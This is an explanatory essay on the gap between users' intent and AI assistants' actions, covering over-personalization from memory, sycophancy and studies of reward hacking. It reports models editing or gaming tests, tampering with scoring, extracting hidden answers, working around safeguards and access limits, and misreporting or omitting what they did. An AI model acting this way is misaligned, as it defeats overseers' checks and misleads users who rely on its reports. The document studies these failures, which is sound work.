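A pleasing answer can miss the user's intent. Suppose the assistant has stored that the user is proud of the dinners they organise. A colleague complains that the last restaurant was too loud, and the user asks whether the complaint was fair. "You chose a great place" will please them, but they asked because they have another dinner to plan, and they need to know if half the team couldn't hear each other. The assistant can use the stored preference to decide how to phrase the bad news, but not to judge whether the restaurant was loud. Some people who ask such a question do just want comfort, and agreeing with them serves their intent. Knowing that a user is proud of their dinners isn't enough for the assistant to tell whether they want comfort or an assessment.

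### What users report

Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* reports several cases, including that of Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah. He told a chatbot about his separation so that it would stop including his wife in travel plans. It then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a bad day at work. He told it to stop offering opinions on the subject, but by his account it "wouldn't let go of it". The chatbot also remembered that he was trying to lose weight and brought that up when he wanted restaurants on a trip, where he didn't plan to diet.

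Other cases begin with a wrong inference. Mike Taylor, a British consultant living in New Jersey, once mentioned where he came from, and a chatbot later recommended a bar for a "proper pint", even though he had moved to America partly for its dive bars. A parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms may later get productivity advice meant for someone with attention difficulties.

These users noticed because the chatbot mentioned what it remembered. The article also gives a hypothetical example of someone who once said they were worried about money and weeks later asks for career advice. The chatbot steers them towards better-paid jobs without saying why. Interviews can't show how common this is, since people don't report influences they never notice.

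### Keeping a preference in its place

A memory entry that keeps the setting, like the one suggested for the budget remark, isn't enough on its own. In the main test by Dabas and colleagues, every memory stated its private setting, yet 50% of GPT-5.4's important settings still got worse. The figure was lower, between 35% and 41%, with memory systems that tended to drop the setting, perhaps because those systems also failed to retrieve some memories.

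In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler approach on PersistBench. They sorted each user's memories under headings such as health, finance and employment, and let the sorting model add others. The share of answers distorted by memories from an unrelated area of life fell by an average of 8.8 points from a baseline of 56%, and models used helpful memories slightly more often. Sycophancy stayed at around 95%. Headings might have kept Del Rosario's divorce out of answers about his work problems, but his diet and restaurants belong under the same heading, so sorting wouldn't separate them.

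Checking whether a preference is relevant before using it has the same problem. Lu and colleagues tested a filter that did this, and for 98.6% of pairs it judged the preference relevant to the request in both situations. The coffee preference is relevant to a coffee order whatever the wristband holds. A classifier that instead judged whether the preference should apply did about as well as Claude Opus 5 did at choosing replies.

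Stricter filters lose useful memories. When Hannoon and colleagues passed on only the memories most similar to the request, distorted answers fell from 56% to 24%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23% to 71%. Dabas and colleagues tried a filter that removed every irrelevant memory in their own benchmark. It kept only 61% of the relevant ones on harder cases, where a filter has to infer, for example, that a follower of the philosopher Peter Singer probably wants vegetarian meals.

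Users can set limits themselves. According to Hindustan Times, Google lets people block particular information from coming up again, much as ChatGPT does with "Don't mention this again". A complete block wouldn't suit Del Rosario, who needed the chatbot to know about the divorce when it planned his trips. He now uses separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, and Taylor has turned memory off. Both lose some of the benefits of memory, such as a reminder that the children need car seats. Jain and colleagues suggest that the assistant show which memories shaped each answer, as ChatGPT did for the trip to Singapore. The user could then see that an old worry about money had influenced the career advice.

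## Models that understand a request and do something else

Gemini 3 Pro used unsuitable preferences in formal letters although it could tell which ones were out of place. Training can produce a more persistent form of this failure. Suppose a company trains its booking assistant on a score that counts tables confirmed within a minute. Our user asks for dinner for eight with a proper vegetarian main course, and the assistant books a grill that confirms instantly but where the only meatless dish is a side salad. When the user asks whether the booking meets the request, the assistant correctly answers that it doesn't. This is reward hacking, in which a model does well on a measure without achieving what the measure was for. In the formula from Liu and colleagues, the inference factor is close to one and the execution factor is low, even though the assistant could have made a better booking.

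A model that takes a request literally still follows its wording, but one that hacks its reward may violate even a clearly worded instruction. Sycophancy can arise similarly when training rewards high ratings and agreeable answers receive them.

To distinguish reward hacking from a misunderstanding, researchers can check whether the model can state what the user wanted, or identify the violation when asked. If it can, but its output still doesn't comply, inferring users' wishes more accurately won't fix the problem. But a model questioned afterwards may notice something it hadn't considered while working, and a model that tends to agree with people may admit to violations it didn't commit. Remarks the model wrote during the task are better evidence, as are violations of rules so explicit that the model had nothing to infer.

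Training can favour this behaviour when faking earns more reward than honest work. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 30% of the time, and a fake solution, written only to satisfy those tests, passes 90% of the time. If each pass earns a reward of 1, but training catches a share d of the fakes and gives them nothing, a fake earns 0.9(1 − d) on average. This is more than the 0.3 average for honest work when d is below two thirds. If a more capable model solves the same task honestly 80% of the time, faking earns more reward only when training catches fewer than one fake in nine. Greater capability therefore makes faking less attractive on any given task, but developers move on to harder tasks as models improve, and a more capable model may also write fakes that are harder to catch.

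### When the tests contradict the task

Programming tasks usually come with a written description and tests that agree with it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to alter the tests so that they no longer agreed. In one task, the right answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Other tasks gain a new test that contradicts an existing one, so that passing both requires cheating. The instructions told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any model whose program passed had broken the instructions.

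GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 tasks from real software projects when one expected answer in the tests was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. A correct solution would have failed these tests. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory checks both succeeded, and explained in a code comment that this was to satisfy the tests.

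Other cases are less clear. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one violation by citing "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would keep working. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

The researchers also varied the instructions on the short problems with contradictory tests. The loosest version asked models to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that prioritised the tests had arguably just guessed wrong about what a confused request meant. But GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 85% of the time even when the instructions no longer mentioned passing the tests. With the strictest version, which told models to stop if they found a flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, from a high of 92%, and o3's fell to 33%. GPT-5 could evidently already recognise a bad test, since a few sentences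 of instructions can't have taught it to.

The strict wording made less difference in the larger projects, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of contradictory tasks with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones. Letting the model end the task by asking for a person to step in helped much more, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to have happened because they had no accepted way to stop without completing the task.

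More capable models generally cheated more in these tests, although among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form. Harder tasks gave them no extra reason to cheat, since none of the tasks could be passed honestly, and faking a solution in a large project takes some understanding of the project. A weak model may therefore have a low cheating rate only because it couldn't find a way to cheat.

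### A shortcut that the agent could have ignored

Most users don't ask for the impossible, so it matters whether models also cheat when honest work would do. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents small data-analysis tasks that contain an optional shortcut. In one, the agent has to predict a number y for each record from 50 measurements x:

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

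The first term is a pattern that the agent can learn. The second, b_e, is an offset specific to the record's source e, such as a device, and does not depend on the measurements. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can get an excellent score by looking up a device's past values, but this doesn't help on a hidden test with new devices.

Across three such tasks and seven agents, judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. In half of the runs, the instructions included a rule against shortcuts of this kind:

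| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 21% |

The column without the rule is weak evidence of disobedience. Those instructions said the goal was to get the best score, and looking up a device's past values is a sensible method if the same devices will appear again, so an agent could reasonably have thought the user wanted it. The rule removes most of that doubt, but the average rate still fell by only 6.2 percentage points, to 54%. GPT-5.4 accounts for much of the drop.

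Kimi K2.5's figure is low because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, not because it was honest. When it did engage with the task, it hacked 47% of the time.

Prasad and colleagues report that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had classified as hacking. But their broad definition of awareness includes runs in which the agent described the shortcut as a successful strategy, as an engineer who saw nothing wrong with it would. Explicit doubts about the method's validity are much better evidence that an agent knew it wasn't doing what the user wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed such doubts in 35% of its hacking runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1%. The judges also counted ordinary optimisation that happened to fit the public test too closely as hacking, so some of the 57% may be honest error.

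Making agents reflect didn't reduce hacking. When they had to label each experiment as valid or not and give a reason, 56.3% of runs involved hacking, compared with 55.6% when they only logged their results. The agents either judged the shortcut to be valid or judged it invalid and used it anyway.

### What makes it more likely

The most direct evidence about training comes from comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four such pairs, in which the further training was reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason. They define "specification gaming" as scoring well through actions that the developers or users didn't intend.

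The researchers built eight settings, only three of which involve coding. In one, a customer-service assistant has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers check whether it leaves out the link more often for angry customers. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. In a third, the model has to summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file, and the scoring program checks little more than the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the file was empty, read the scoring program and invented a summary.

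Reasoning training increased the rate of gaming in all four pairs of models, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, which resemble the problems developers often use for this training. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, because some earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to game them. Having models reason more during a task had a smaller effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference could be due to chance.

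Rankings of models vary from test to test. Claude models gamed least in these eight settings and Grok 4 gamed most, but newer Claude models had the highest rates of gaming on the data-analysis tasks. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's score on other tests to predict whether it will cut corners in the company's own work.

Models may also be more likely to cheat when a task is going badly. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern in three models' internal activations that tracks how badly a task is going. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated. Weakening it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but weakening it further made the model interpret failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was no different when the model cheated than when it failed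 honestly. Where weakening the pattern reduces cheating, it does so without improving the model's understanding of the request, which fits the idea that misunderstanding isn't the cause.

### An ability that depends on the scoring

Reward hacking also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time it takes a person, that a model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

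METR had seen cheating before. Zhong and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that o3 had tampered with a program's clock to mislead the scoring. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

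| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, which nobody knows. The model's true ability may well lie above 11.3 hours, but a user who wants a long task done properly should expect something closer to the lowest figure.

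A benchmark that accepts whatever passes its tests counts a hacked task as a success, so part of the intent gap appears in the results as extra capability. METR adds that its own prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions.

### Decisions that no instruction covers

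More capable models also get longer tasks. A request for a restaurant table involves perhaps ten choices. If the user instead asks an agent to organise a two-day trip for the team, it has to choose trains and rooms, decide who sits with whom, word the invitations and work out whether it may pay a deposit with the company card. No request could cover all of this in advance. Suppose there are 200 choices, each independent of the others and each with a 99% chance of matching what the user wants. The chance that all of them match is

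$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each of 200 choices right has an 82% chance of getting them all right. The probabilities multiply as they do for a long list of instructions, except that here nobody wrote the list. Better models don't necessarily complete a larger share of runs without a mistake, because users may give them longer tasks. If an agent improves from 99% to 99.9% per choice, and users respond by giving it tasks with 2,000 choices instead of 200, the share of runs without a mistake stays at about 13%.

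Real choices aren't independent. An agent that wrongly assumes the trip is a reward for hard work, when its purpose is to settle a dispute between two halves of the team, will get a whole series of choices wrong. Suppose the 200 choices come in 20 groups of ten, and each group has a 99% chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong. Then 82% of runs contain no mistakes, compared with 13% when choices are independent. Runs average two mistakes in both cases, so those with any mistakes contain more of them, an average of about 11 compared with 2.3. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, while a check along the way can catch several at once.

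The choices also don't all matter equally. Nobody will mind if the invitation uses the wrong font. If only five of the 200 choices are important, an agent that gets each right 99% of the time gets all five right in 95% of runs. But the agent may handle the important choices worst. If it gets each of them right only 90% of the time, it gets all five right in 59% of runs. The important choices often concern permission, such as whether the agent may sign a contract with the hotel or email people outside the company. Users rarely give instructions about these because it doesn't occur to them that an assistant might do such things.

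A more persistent agent has more chances to overstep. Suppose each attempt to get past an obstacle has a 2% chance of leading an agent to do something it has no permission to do. An agent that gives up after one attempt oversteps 2% of the time. One that tries fifty times oversteps at least once 64% of the time, even though it understands the request equally well and is no more inclined to overstep on any given attempt.

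### Exceeding the scope of a request in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user. The new one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its permitted environment.

In one case, a model was working on a public contest to train small language models. It was told to post results only to Slack, but the contest rules told participants to submit them publicly. The model got around a restriction on outside access and submitted its results publicly. The conflicting instructions might excuse a wrong guess about where to post, but the word "only" and the restriction both indicated that it should not post publicly.

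In another, clearer case of a model understanding a request without complying, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. After a safeguard blocked it, the model worked around the safeguard and openly said it was doing so, both to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can halt it. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept their behaviour in line for longer. Some of the overstepping therefore happened because the models failed to use earlier text, which better use of context can fix. OpenAI then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI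 judged the misses to be low in severity.

In September, OpenAI called off the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It also deceived users more than its predecessor did, for example by not accurately disclosing what it had or hadn't done.

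Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the same model had improved in another respect, "model laziness", according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. A lazy agent stops before the work is complete, which is also an intent gap. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Persistence alone doesn't solve this, because a user who asks an agent to book dinner wants it to work around a full restaurant but not a spending limit.

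OpenAI's guidelines for its models now address this more directly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully follow the guidelines. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, which means users can explicitly override it. This suits users who have considered the side effects and accept them, but it doesn't help with side effects they never considered.

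### Whether better models are easier to correct

There is a good case that this kind of failure will shrink. Anthropic's newer models cheated less than an older one on the impossible programming tasks, so cheating doesn't have to rise with capability. The same clear instruction reduced cheating to 33% in o3 and to 1% in GPT-5. On the data-analysis tasks, GPT-5.4 responded to the rule far more than any other agent. Training OpenAI's long-running model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer runs.

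A model that understands a request is also easier to correct, because the developer only has to change what it does with that understanding. An instruction to report flawed tests doesn't help a model that can't tell a flawed test from a sound one until someone teaches it the difference. In the empty-file setting, telling models to skip any task they couldn't do reduced the rate of invented summaries to below 3% for every model except Grok, which fell to 7%. That instruction works for many kinds of missing information. Banning one shortcut is less useful, because the developer has to think of the shortcut first.

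Better models can help with supervision too. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating in the larger software projects, Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65% of it and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50%. Both missed a lot, partly because some cheating models gave plausible explanations.

A falling rate of cheating may not mean that a model has improved. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it reassuring that the model's faults were so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them. A lower rate of cheating is better evidence of improvement when the model can't tell that it is being tested. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

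According to the same document, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For someone who has delegated a long task, such omissions may matter more than an occasional wrong choice. If the agent reports that the hotel it booked has no step-free rooms, the user can still cancel. If it leaves this out, the user may not find out until a colleague who uses a wheelchair arrives.
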